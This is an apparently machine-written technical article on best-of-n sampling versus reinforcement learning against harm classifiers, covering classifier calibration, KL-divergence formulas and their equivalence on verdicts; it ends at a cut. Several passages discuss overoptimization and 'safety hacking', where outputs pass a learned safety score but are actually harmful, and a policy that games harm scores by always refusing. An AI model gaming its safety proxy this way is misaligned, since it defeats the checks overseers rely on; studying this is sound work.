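# Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning against harm classifiers at the same KL budget

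## Harm scores, two ways to optimize them, and the KL budget

A harm classifier is a model that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, for example because it is insulting or would help someone plan a crime. Online platforms adopted these classifiers to moderate what people post. Developers of large language models now also run them on model outputs, and can use the scores to steer what the model writes. Best-of-n sampling does this by drawing several outputs from the model and keeping the one with the best score. Reinforcement learning (RL) does it by changing the model's weights so that well-scored outputs become more likely. Both methods change the distribution of outputs from that of the original model, and researchers often compare the methods by the size of that change, measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

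In RL, a language model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt. The reference policy is the model before any optimization, and drift is a policy's distance from the reference policy.

### What a harm classifier returns

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective API since 2017 as a free service for scoring comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines its main attribute, toxicity, as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Separate scores cover threats, insults, profanity and a few other attributes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as 31 December 2026. Perspective API matters here because so much published evidence relies on it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026)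 found 241 papers that use or study it.

Llama Guard is a guard model, a newer type of harm classifier that is itself a language model. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) annotated about 14,000 prompts and responses, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of them and kept the rest for evaluation. The model reads a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it also lists the categories violated. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a larger successor with the same output format and 14 hazard categories, including violent crimes and defamation.

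Numbers lie behind that one word. Before a language model writes a token, it computes for every candidate a logit, which can be any real number. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the logits into a probability by keeping only the two that matter, z(unsafe) and z(safe), and rescaling:

s = exp(z(unsafe)) / [exp(z(unsafe)) + exp(z(safe))]

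Dividing top and bottom by exp(z(unsafe)) gives s = 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ)), where ℓ = z(unsafe) − z(safe). The quantity ℓ is the log-odds of harm, ln(s / (1 − s)). A classifier's output therefore comes in three forms. The log-odds has no upper or lower limit. The harm score s lies between 0 and 1. The verdict is the yes-or-no flag that results from cutting the harm score at a threshold. Three invented texts show how much each form keeps:

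| Text | Log-odds | Harm score | Verdict at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9.2 | 0.0001 | pass |
| B | −4.6 | 0.01 | pass |
| C | 0.85 | 0.70 | flag |

Texts A and B differ by 4.6 in log-odds but by less than 0.01 in harm score, and they get the same verdict. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the same text with log-odds as with harm scores. With verdicts, A and B tie, and it has to choose between them at random. RL also responds to the size of the differences, so training on log-odds rewards the step from B to A far more than training on harm scores does.

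Perspective has similar layers. Google (2020) documents a raw score, which every model has and which can take any value, and a probability score between 0 and 1, which is the default. Google recommends the raw score mainly for debugging. Users choose their own threshold for the verdict, and their choices differ. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* gives 0.8 as the default at which its comment software warns a writer, while the benchmark RealToxicityPrompts counts a text as toxic above 0.5. A comment that scores 0.6 therefore counts as toxic in the benchmark but doesn't trigger Coral's default warning. Developers of guard models often pass on only the verdict, which *ProbGuard* (2026) criticizes because it discards the uncertainty in the model's output.

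Researchers disagree about how far a harm score can be read as a probability. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) treats Perspective's score as calibrated, meaning that about 70% of texts with a score of 0.7 should be toxic. On this reading, a higher score means more certainty that a text is toxic, not greater severity. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real stream of text. Suppose 0.7 is exactly right on the balanced data, so the odds that a text is toxic are 7 to 3. If only one text in ten is toxic, and the two classes otherwise look the same as before, then by Bayes' rule the odds shrink by a factor of nine and the true probability is about 21%. Every text's log-odds fall by the same amount, ln 9 or about 2.2, so the ranking stays the same, but a threshold chosen on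 the balanced data no longer corresponds to the same probability.

Guard models can also be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 datasets and found them overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 24 percentage points on model responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which used a different mix of datasets, reports 9.5 points for the same model and 12.7 for Llama Guard 4. This much variation across test data is a reason to trust the harm score more as a ranking than as a probability.

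### Selecting outputs and training the model

At inference time, best-of-n sampling draws n independent outputs from the reference policy for a given prompt, scores each with the classifier, and returns the one with the lowest harm score. It doesn't change the policy's weights, but each answer requires n generations.

Threshold rejection sampling fixes a threshold score instead of the number of samples. The system draws one output, returns it if its harm score is below the threshold, and otherwise draws again. Flagged outputs have probability zero, and all the others keep their probabilities relative to one another. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses this distribution, the reference policy conditioned on passing the filter, as the baseline for its analysis. In practice the loop needs a limit. Welbl and colleagues drew at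 most four outputs and returned the first with a score below 0.01. On prompts where none of the four passed, they returned the one with the lowest score, as best-of-4 would.

Many papers also call best-of-n "rejection sampling", but it differs from threshold rejection sampling when several outputs pass the threshold. Best-of-n picks the output with the best score, while threshold rejection sampling takes the first one that passes.

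RL moves the work into training, in a loop:

1. The current policy writes outputs to a batch of prompts.
2. The classifier scores them, and the training program turns each score into a reward, for example minus the harm score.
3. The program subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference policy.
4. It updates the weights so that outputs with a high net reward become more likely, and the loop starts again.

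The quantity that this loop tries to maximize is

expected reward − β · KL(optimized policy ‖ reference policy)

where β sets the price of drift. The exact maximum has a known form, the tilted policy: the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the whole rescaled to sum to one. Actual training, with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), only approximates it. After training, an answer costs a single generation.

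### KL and why people budget it

For one prompt, the KL of an optimized policy π from the reference policy π₀ is a sum over all outputs y:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Suppose that outputs come in only two kinds, and that the reference policy writes a harmful one 10% of the time. An optimized policy brings this down to 1%. The KL is then

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) = −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071 nats

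where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Removing harmful outputs altogether would cost ln(1/0.90), or 0.105 nats. An unchanged policy has a KL of zero.

Real outputs come in far more than two kinds, so 0.071 nats is only the minimum KL that the change requires. A policy reaches this minimum only if it does not change the relative probabilities of outputs within each group. Any change in style, length or topic that accompanies the fall in harm adds to the KL without reducing harm further.

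A KL budget is the largest KL that a developer allows an optimized policy. With best-of-n, the developer can stay within the budget by choosing n, since the KL is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. With RL, the KL depends on β and the length of training. The two methods usually reach very different KLs. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RL from human feedback, puts PPO's KL much higher than best-of-n's. A comparison that ignores the budget may therefore only show which method moved further from the original policy.

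People budget KL partly to protect the model's abilities. The reference policy already writes fluent and useful text, but text can get a low harm score without being fluent or useful. A model could get a very low harm score by answering every prompt with the same polite refusal. If the reference policy gives that refusal with probability 0.001, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference, which is more than a modest budget allows. Lambert adds that researchers watch KL during training because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

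The KL budget is also meant to keep the classifier on familiar text. The classifier's error rates hold for text like the text they were measured on, and they can change depending on which model wrote it. When Liu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on answers from ten language models, its calibration error ranged from 17 points on Qwen to 36.5 on Koala. Heavy optimization in effect gives the classifier text from another unfamiliar model. But a small KL only keeps the text close to the reference policy's, and the classifier may not suit that text either. Welbl and colleagues point out that Perspective was trained on forum comments and that scoring any language model's output is outside its intended use.

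### Proxy, gold and judged harm

The harm score is a proxy, optimized in place of something that nobody can compute directly. The gold measure is whatever represents the real aim. Wachi and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically, between a learned safety score from 0 to 1 and an unknown true safety function. They define safety hacking as selecting an output that passes the learned score but fails the true function.

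Overoptimization is the range in which the proxy still improves while the gold measure gets worse. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Under overoptimization, the model gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, and the problem is the score itself. Researchers have charted this pattern for ordinary reward models, where a high score is good and the gold curve rises before it falls. For harm, lower is better, so overoptimization occurs when the harm score keeps falling but actual harm, after falling at first, starts to rise. If actual harm only levels off, further optimization is useless but doesn't count as overoptimization.

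In most experiments, the gold measure for harm is judged harm, which is harm as scored by something the experimenters did not optimize, such as human raters or a second classifier. Welbl and colleagues hold that human judgement must be the final authority, and gave each sample to at least three annotators. A second classifier is cheaper but can make the same errors as the first. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers labelled data with Perspective, trained models on those labels and then graded the models with Perspective, so an error common to all three steps went undetected. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective over time without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by a net 49%. Judged harm from two years may therefore not be comparable, even when both papers name the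 same classifier.

### One prompt in numbers

Take a single prompt to which the reference policy gives a harmful output 10% of the time. At a fixed threshold, the classifier has a miss rate of 10% (it passes one harmful output in ten) and a false alarm rate of 5% (it flags one harmless output in twenty). All outputs then divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
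| Harmless | 4.5% | 85.5% | 90.0% |
| Total | 13.5% | 86.5% | 100.0% |

The classifier flags 13.5% of outputs, a third of them wrongly. Threshold rejection sampling needs about 1.16 draws per answer on this prompt and lowers the harmful share from 10% to about 1.2% (1.0/86.5).

These error rates are optimistic. The NVIDIA-hosted model card for Llama Guard 4 lists a recall of 69% (a miss rate of 31%) and a false positive rate of 11% for English outputs on an in-house test set. At those rates, about 3.7% of the outputs that pass the filter for the same prompt would be harmful.

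The verdict can't reduce harm any further, because it treats the missed 1.0% and the harmless 85.5% alike. Any further gain requires using the harm score or the log-odds to prefer outputs that score well below the threshold over those just under it. This helps if the missed harmful outputs score close to the threshold. If some of them get the lowest scores of all, the preference makes them more common. Best-of-n and RL apply this preference in different ways, with different side effects on the rest of the text. Which of them lowers judged harm more at equal KL, and does judged harm rise again if either is pushed further?

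## What best-of-n costs in KL

Comparing best-of-n with RL at equal KL requires a KL figure for each. For RL, a developer samples outputs from the trained policy and averages the log ratio of each output's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. This calculation is impractical for best-of-n, because the probability that best-of-4 returns a particular answer depends on how that answer ranks among everything else the reference policy might have written, which nobody can list. Researchers therefore often use the upper limit from the previous section, ln n − (n − 1)/n, as the KL itself, since it depends only on n. This formula approximates the KL well when almost every output has its own score, but poorly when the classifier only labels outputs harmful or harmless.

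### The formula when no two outputs tie

Every possible output has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no better. The classifier scores an output at u = 0.9 as at least as harmless as 90% of what the reference policy writes. If no two outputs tie and no single output has a noticeable probability, the rank of an output sampled from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

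Best-of-n returns the highest-ranked of n draws. Its rank is below u only if all n draws are below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·uⁿ⁻¹. A single draw has density 1 at every rank, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, an output at the top (u = 1) becomes four times as likely, one at u = 0.5 half as likely, and one at u = 0.25 a sixteenth as likely.

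KL is the average of the log of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | ln n, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |

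The last column gives the KL divergence a method would have if it always returned an output from the top 1/n of the distribution. Hilton and Gao (2022), in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, call this the naive guess and say that it is roughly correct. The KL divergence of best-of-n is up to one nat lower because its winner is often outside the top 1/n. The winner of four draws is in the top quarter 68% of the time, and for large n the winner is in the top 1/n about 63% of the time.

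The formula does not depend on the model, the prompt or the classifier. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats, so best-of-n is practical only for small KL budgets. Hilton and Gao estimate that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave the formula without proof in a footnote to an appendix. The paper compared PPO with best-of-n on summaries, with n as high as 2048, which comes to 6.6 nats. At a given average reward, human labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, but PPO had moved further from the starting model. Hilton and Gao added that the formula requires that no single output have positive probability, a condition that language models never strictly meet. Later papers mostly used the formula without mentioning this condition. For example, *Training Language Models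 with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula to report 3.17 nats for best-of-64, in the same table as sample-based KL estimates for fine-tuned models.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the true KL never exceeds ln n − (n − 1)/n and can be far below it. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability ½. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The good output's probability can at most double, from ½ to 1, so the KL can't exceed ln 2 (0.693 nats) for any n.

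| n | True KL | Formula | Beirami and colleagues' estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 | 0.693 |
| 1000 | 0.693 | 5.909 | 0.693 |

The derivation goes wrong here because the good output takes up the whole upper half of the rank scale. The integral treats u = 0.99 and u = 0.51 as different outputs and boosts the first much more than the second, although both are the same text. That difference in boost adds KL in the formula but not in the actual policy.

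Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived the same bound differently. He starts with n random draws from an exponential distribution, for which the KL between the largest draw and a single draw is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. An order-preserving transformation turns these draws into numbers distributed like the scores of n outputs. By the data processing inequality, applying the same transformation to two distributions can't increase the KL between them, but can reduce it if distinct values are merged. So the formula is an upper bound, and it is exact if scores vary continuously and each belongs to a single output.

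For a real model, the error depends on how often outputs repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1)·C, where C is the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are identical. This bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.008 nats at n = 64. At n = 1000 the bound rises to just under 2 nats, but the true error can be much smaller. In numerical tests with equally likely outputs, the formula stayed close to the true KL as long as n was well below the number of outputs.

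Short answers often repeat word for word, but paragraph-length ones rarely do. When Beirami and colleagues tried prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was already well above their tighter bound at n of about 20. Refusals could also make the formula overestimate the KL. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with one stock refusal 60% of the time, and the classifier gives this refusal the best score. Best-of-n can at most raise the refusal's probability from 0.6 to 1, so the KL can't exceed −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. The formula passes this limit at n = 4.

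For such cases Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses ε, the probability of the returned output under the reference policy:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1)·ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The estimate treats the returned output as the best one possible, occupying the top of the rank scale from 1 − ε to 1. Its first term is the integral from the original formula, taken only over ranks below 1 − ε. Its second term counts the ranks above 1 − ε as a single output. The estimate is never larger than the original formula's value, and the two are almost the same when ε is tiny. A developer computes the estimate for many best-of-n draws and takes the average.

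The authors conjecture that this average is never below the true KL. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases. The estimate can be noisy when ε varies widely between draws, for example when a rare, high-scoring output appears in only some batches.

Later theoretical papers correctly state the formula as an upper bound, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026).

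### When the classifier returns only a verdict

Outputs usually tie when a classifier gives only verdicts. Beirami and colleagues assume that every output has a different score. Mroueh lets many outputs share a score, which he considers more realistic, and the bound on KL still holds. For verdicts, though, the bound is very loose, and the true KL is easy to calculate.

Let p be the flagged rate, the share of the reference policy's outputs that the classifier flags for a given prompt. If at least one of the n draws passes, best-of-n returns a passing output, chosen at random. It returns a flagged output only if the classifier flags all n, so the flagged share falls from p to pⁿ. Within the flagged group and within the passing group, the relative probabilities of outputs don't change. The KL is therefore the same as between two coins that land on "flagged" with probabilities pⁿ and p:

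KL = pⁿ · ln(pⁿ/p) + (1 − pⁿ) · ln((1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p))

The first term is never positive, and the second is never above −ln(1 − p). That gives a ceiling of −ln(1 − p) nats for every n. In the example from the previous section, the classifier flags 13.5% of outputs, and 1.0% of all outputs are harmful ones that it misses:

| n | Flagged share | Harmful share | True KL | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
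| 1 | 13.5% | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 2.35% | 0.088 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 1.18% | 0.143 | 0.636 |
| 16 | almost 0 | 1.16% | 0.145 | 1.835 |
| 64 | almost 0 | 1.16% | 0.145 | 3.174 |

By n = 4, the policy has changed almost as much as the classifier's verdicts allow, and drawing more samples takes more computing time but changes the policy little.

About a third of the 0.145 nats comes from false alarms. If the classifier missed as many harmful outputs but never flagged a harmless one, it would flag 9% of outputs and the ceiling would be −ln 0.91, or 0.094 nats. The harmful share would end up at 1.1%, almost the same as before.

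The ceiling varies greatly from prompt to prompt. It is 2.3 nats for a provocative prompt with a flagged rate of 90%, and best-of-64 nearly reaches it. For an innocuous prompt with a flagged rate of 0.1%, the ceiling is 0.001 nats. On a test set with 95 such innocuous prompts and five prompts on which the classifier flags half of the outputs, best-of-4 has an average KL of 0.024 nats, while the formula gives 0.64, about 27 times as much.

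Beirami and colleagues' estimator doesn't correct this error if ε remains the probability of the returned text. A long answer has a tiny probability, so the estimator reduces to the original formula. The relevant probability is the total for all outputs with the same verdict. A developer who knows this total can compute the exact KL from the two-coin expression, without an estimator.

Rounded harm scores can cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose a service reports scores to two decimals and 30% of a model's outputs for some prompt score 0.00. Best-of-n can't distinguish between these outputs, so its KL can't exceed −ln 0.30, or 1.2 nats, even though the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16. Unrounded scores or log-odds avoid most such ties.

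In a variant called soft best-of-n, KL has a ceiling even without ties, provided the rewards have a fixed range. The method draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · reward), so better outputs are more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* shows that its KL is at most ln(n / [1 + (n − 1)·exp(−λR)]), where rewards run from 0 to R. If the reward is one minus the harm score, R is 1 and the bound approaches λ nats as n grows. With λ = 1, soft best-of-64 has a KL of at most 0.97 nats. Log-odds have no fixed range, so this ceiling doesn't apply when they are the reward.

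### What threshold rejection sampling costs

Threshold rejection sampling has an exact KL that doesn't depend on whether outputs tie. If the acceptance rate is a, each output that passes becomes 1/a times as likely as before. The log of the probability ratio is then the same for everything the system can return, so

KL = −ln a

With an acceptance rate of 86.5%, this is 0.145 nats, the maximum KL divergence for best-of-n with verdicts. Both methods approach the same limit because, with enough draws, best-of-n almost always finds an output that passes and returns a random passing output.

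A developer can estimate this KL without computing any output probabilities. Beirami and colleagues, who call the method "rewind-and-repeat", show that the developer only needs to record M, the number of draws each answer took, and average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) over many answers. An answer accepted at the first draw contributes 0, at the second 1, and at the third 1.5. The expected value of this average is −ln a.

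With several prompts, the estimator computes the KL for each prompt and then averages. If a model has an acceptance rate of 99% on one prompt and 10% on another, the average KL is (0.01 + 2.30)/2, or 1.16 nats. Taking the negative log of the average acceptance rate, 54.5%, would underestimate it at 0.61 nats.

When every output has its own score, best-of-n uses a KL budget better than threshold rejection. One measure of this is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected output scores better than a fresh draw from the reference policy. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at a KL of 0.64 nats. A threshold with the same KL accepts 53% of outputs and wins only 74% of the time, because it picks among the passing outputs without regard to score.

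However, threshold rejection makes better use of computing time. That threshold needs about 1.9 draws per answer instead of four. A stricter threshold that accepts a quarter of outputs needs four draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time, but its KL is 1.39 nats. Beirami and colleagues consider the best combination of reward, KL and computing time an open problem. They calculate win rates from the score that the method optimizes, so these rates don't show which method lowers judged harm more.

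Welbl and colleagues derived a related limit while asking whether loss per token, a standard measure of model quality, would detect the side effects of filtering. Loss per token is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of existing text. Their version of threshold rejection accepts a flagged output with a small probability ε, so that the loop can't run forever. Filtering then multiplies each output's probability by 1 or by ε, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 can only raise them. No document's probability falls below ε times its original value, so the loss per token on a document of T tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/T. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and a document of 500 tokens, that is only 0.037 nats.

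The KL budget limits KL(π ‖ π₀), which averages over what the filtered system writes and so depends on the acceptance rate. Loss averages over existing documents, including those the filter would block, so it depends on ε. In the running example, if the documents are the reference policy's own outputs and ε is 10⁻⁸, the KL is 0.145 nats but the total loss rises by 0.135 × 18.4 − 0.145, or 2.3 nats per document. Best-of-n shows the same contrast. Mroueh's upper bound on the KL in the reverse direction is n − 1 − ln n, which is 59 nats at n = 64 instead of 3.17.

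Even the larger figure is hard to notice, though, when it is spread over hundreds of tokens. Welbl and colleagues warn that a filter could block every text that mentions female actors and still add little to loss per token. A KL budget has the same limitation. If such texts make up 5% of a model's outputs, removing all of them adds 0.05 nats of KL.

### Where verdict-based results belong on a KL plot

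The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n overstates the KL of verdict-based selection. In the running example, it gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, but the actual KL is 0.14. A developer with a budget of 0.2 nats who relied on the formula would stop at n = 2 and leave 2.35% of outputs harmful. Every n actually fits within that budget, and n = 4 would halve that share.

The same error distorts comparisons with RL. A researcher who gives RL the 0.64 nats that the formula assigns to best-of-4 allows it about four and a half times the KL that best-of-4 actually used, so any advantage RL then shows may come from the larger budget. Beirami and colleagues call published best-of-n curves based on the formula conservative, because the true trade-off is at least as good as the plotted one. Stiennon and colleagues' finding that PPO drifts further than best-of-n still holds after the correction, because a lower KL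 for best-of-n only widens the gap.

The shape of the curve can also mislead. On this prompt, verdict-based best-of-n moves the policy by only about 0.002 nats between n = 4 and n = 1000, but an axis based on the formula shows KL rising from 0.64 to 5.91 nats. Because harm stays flat over that range, a reader could conclude that the classifier withstands heavy optimization, even though the policy moves too little to test this.

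## What ideal RL achieves at the same KL

RL has no formula like ln n − (n − 1)/n for its KL, but we know the best result it could reach, which is the tilted policy from the first section. When the classifier gives only verdicts, best-of-n produces the same kind of policy on any single prompt. The two methods differ over many prompts, or when the classifier returns scores.

### Why no policy beats the tilted policy

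Let r(y) be the reward of output y, π₀ the reference policy and π* the tilted policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z. If this expression replaces the reward in RL's objective, then for any policy π

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

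The term β · ln Z is the same for every policy. KL(π ‖ π*) is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*. The tilted policy π* is therefore the only policy that maximizes the objective.

The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective also has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL. If another policy had the same KL and a higher expected reward, it would score higher on the objective, so the first policy would not be the maximizer. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, fix a KL budget instead of a penalty and get the same family of policies, with β chosen so that the policy uses the whole budget. Lowering β traces the best possible curve of expected reward against KL.

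By the same equation, a policy with the same KL as π* but an expected reward lower by ε has a KL of ε/β from π*. If β = 0.1 and the policy's average harm score is 0.05 higher than that of π*, its KL from π* is 0.5 nats.

Mroueh derives an upper bound on how much any algorithm can raise the expected reward at a given KL. For a reward with a range of 1, such as minus the harm score, the bound is √(KL/2). A budget of 0.02 nats can therefore lower the average harm score by at most 0.10. On a prompt where the classifier flags half of the outputs, the ideal policy almost reaches this bound, since lowering the flagged share from 50% to 40% takes 0.0201 nats.

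These results apply to the proxy harm score. No policy with the same KL has a lower average score than the tilted policy, but another policy may well have lower judged harm.

### How close best-of-n comes

Three theoretical results compare best-of-n with the ideal, each under different assumptions.

Yang and colleagues prove that the KL between best-of-n and the tilted policy, divided by the output length m, goes to zero as m grows. They assume that the model draws each token independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is a sum of rewards for single tokens. They set n = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token, so the required number of draws grows exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, an output of 200 tokens needs about 22,000 draws.

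*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* drops the independence assumption and lets each token depend on the ones just before it, but still requires the reward to be a sum over neighbouring pieces of text. A harm score doesn't fit this requirement, because it stays below 1 however long the text is.

Simulations by Yang and colleagues suggest that the two policies can be close even when outputs are short. For randomly generated models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL between the two policies was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

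Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, need no assumption about length, but they measure success by win rate instead of expected reward. They assume rewards vary continuously, so no two outputs tie. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL is then a tilted policy that uses the output's rank u as its reward. Best-of-n multiplies probabilities by n·uⁿ⁻¹, while this optimum multiplies them by a constant times exp(cu). The two curves have similar shapes. At the KL of best-of-2, the optimum wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. At the KL of best-of-4, the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%. The gap is largest at n = 2 and is always below one percentage point.

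Mroueh's result seems to suit harm scores best, because it covers any reward with a fixed range and any finite n, but the bound it gives, though valid, can be too loose to be useful. It bounds the KL between best-of-n and the tilted policy with a budget of ln n nats. The bound contains the factors exp(−budget/2) and exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. A larger budget shrinks the first factor but requires a smaller β, which can make exp(R/β) grow much faster than exp(−budget/2) shrinks. If a prompt's harm scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and n = 4, the bound is about 360,000 nats, while the actual KL between the two policies is 0.42.

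The two policies can also be identical. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, if no two outputs have the same reward, this happens only when the reward has a maximum and the amounts by which outputs fall below it follow an exponential distribution. Harm scores that cluster near zero and quickly become rarer above it come close to this pattern. If such scores average 0.05, best-of-4 and ideal RL with β = 0.05/3 both multiply the probability of a text with harm score s by about 4 · exp(−60s).

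### Verdicts on a single prompt

When the classifier returns verdicts, the two methods agree on any single prompt, without assumptions about length or the distribution of scores. The argument below derives this result from the formulas already given; it is not quoted from the literature.

Let the reward be 1 for an output that passes and 0 for a flagged one, and let p be the flagged rate under the reference policy. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. The relative probabilities of outputs within each group stay as they were, and only the split between the groups changes. The new flagged rate q satisfies

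ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − 1/β

Best-of-n also changes only this split, lowering the flagged rate to pⁿ. For both methods, the KL is therefore the two-coin KL from the previous section, which depends only on p and the new flagged rate q. Each q below p gives a different KL, so when the two methods have the same KL, they have the same flagged rate and give every output the same probability. In the running example, where p is 13.5%, best-of-2 is the same policy as ideal RL with β = 0.47, and best-of-4 matches β = 0.16. The methods differ only in that β can take any value, while n must be a whole number.

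The policies are identical, so their judged harm is the same even if the classifier makes errors. If the classifier misses a harmful output, both methods raise that output's probability by the same factor.

The choice between win rate and expected reward doesn't matter here either. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the two measures coincide up to a constant factor when rewards are binary. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is ½ + (p − q)/2, so it rises by half as much as the flagged rate falls.

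### Many prompts, one budget

A developer normally sets one n or one β for all prompts and averages the KL over them. The two methods then divide the KL budget differently across prompts. Best-of-n turns each prompt's flagged rate p into pⁿ. Ideal RL lowers every prompt's log-odds of a flagged output by the same amount, 1/β.

Using the same β for every prompt divides an average KL budget among the prompts in the way that maximizes average reward. Mroueh's version of the problem implies this because it has a single multiplier for all prompts. At the optimum, a small increase in KL on any prompt raises its reward by β times that increase. If reward rose faster on one prompt than on another, shifting KL from the second to the first would raise the average reward without raising the average KL.

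Take two prompts with flagged rates of 1% and 50%. Best-of-4 matches ideal RL with β = 0.07 on the first prompt and β = 0.37 on the second, so the last bit of KL buys about five times as much on the second. The next table compares best-of-4 with ideal RL that has a single β, chosen to give the same average KL:

| Flagged rate before | Best-of-4: flagged rate | Best-of-4: KL | Ideal RL: flagged rate | Ideal RL: KL |
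|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000001% | 0.010 | 0.066% | 0.008 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 0.459 | 6.16% | 0.462 |
| Average | 3.125% | 0.235 | 3.113% | 0.235 |

Best-of-4 removes nearly every flagged output on the first prompt, which had few to begin with. Ideal RL removes fewer of them and uses the KL this frees to remove more flagged outputs on the second prompt. This frees very little KL, because removing every flagged output on the first prompt takes only 0.01 nats, and the two methods' average flagged rates differ by about 0.01 percentage points.

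The difference grows when most prompts are nearly clean. If 99 prompts in 100 have a flagged rate of 1% and the other has 50%, best-of-4 lowers the average flagged rate to 0.063%, while ideal RL with the same average KL lowers it to 0.050%. Most of the improvement comes from the one provocative prompt, where RL lowers the flagged rate to 2.5%, compared with 6.25% for best-of-4.

The contrast is clearest on very provocative prompts. When 90% of the model's outputs on a prompt are flagged, best-of-4 still returns a flagged output 66% of the time. RL with the β used for the table would lower this to 37%, at a KL of 0.83 nats instead of 0.22. A developer could make best-of-n more like RL by drawing more samples on such prompts and fewer on harmless ones.

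This advantage depends on how the developer defines the budget. If each prompt has its own limit, RL can't move KL between prompts. The two methods are then equivalent again when the classifier returns verdicts, except that best-of-n requires n to be a whole number.

### Ranks and the size of scores

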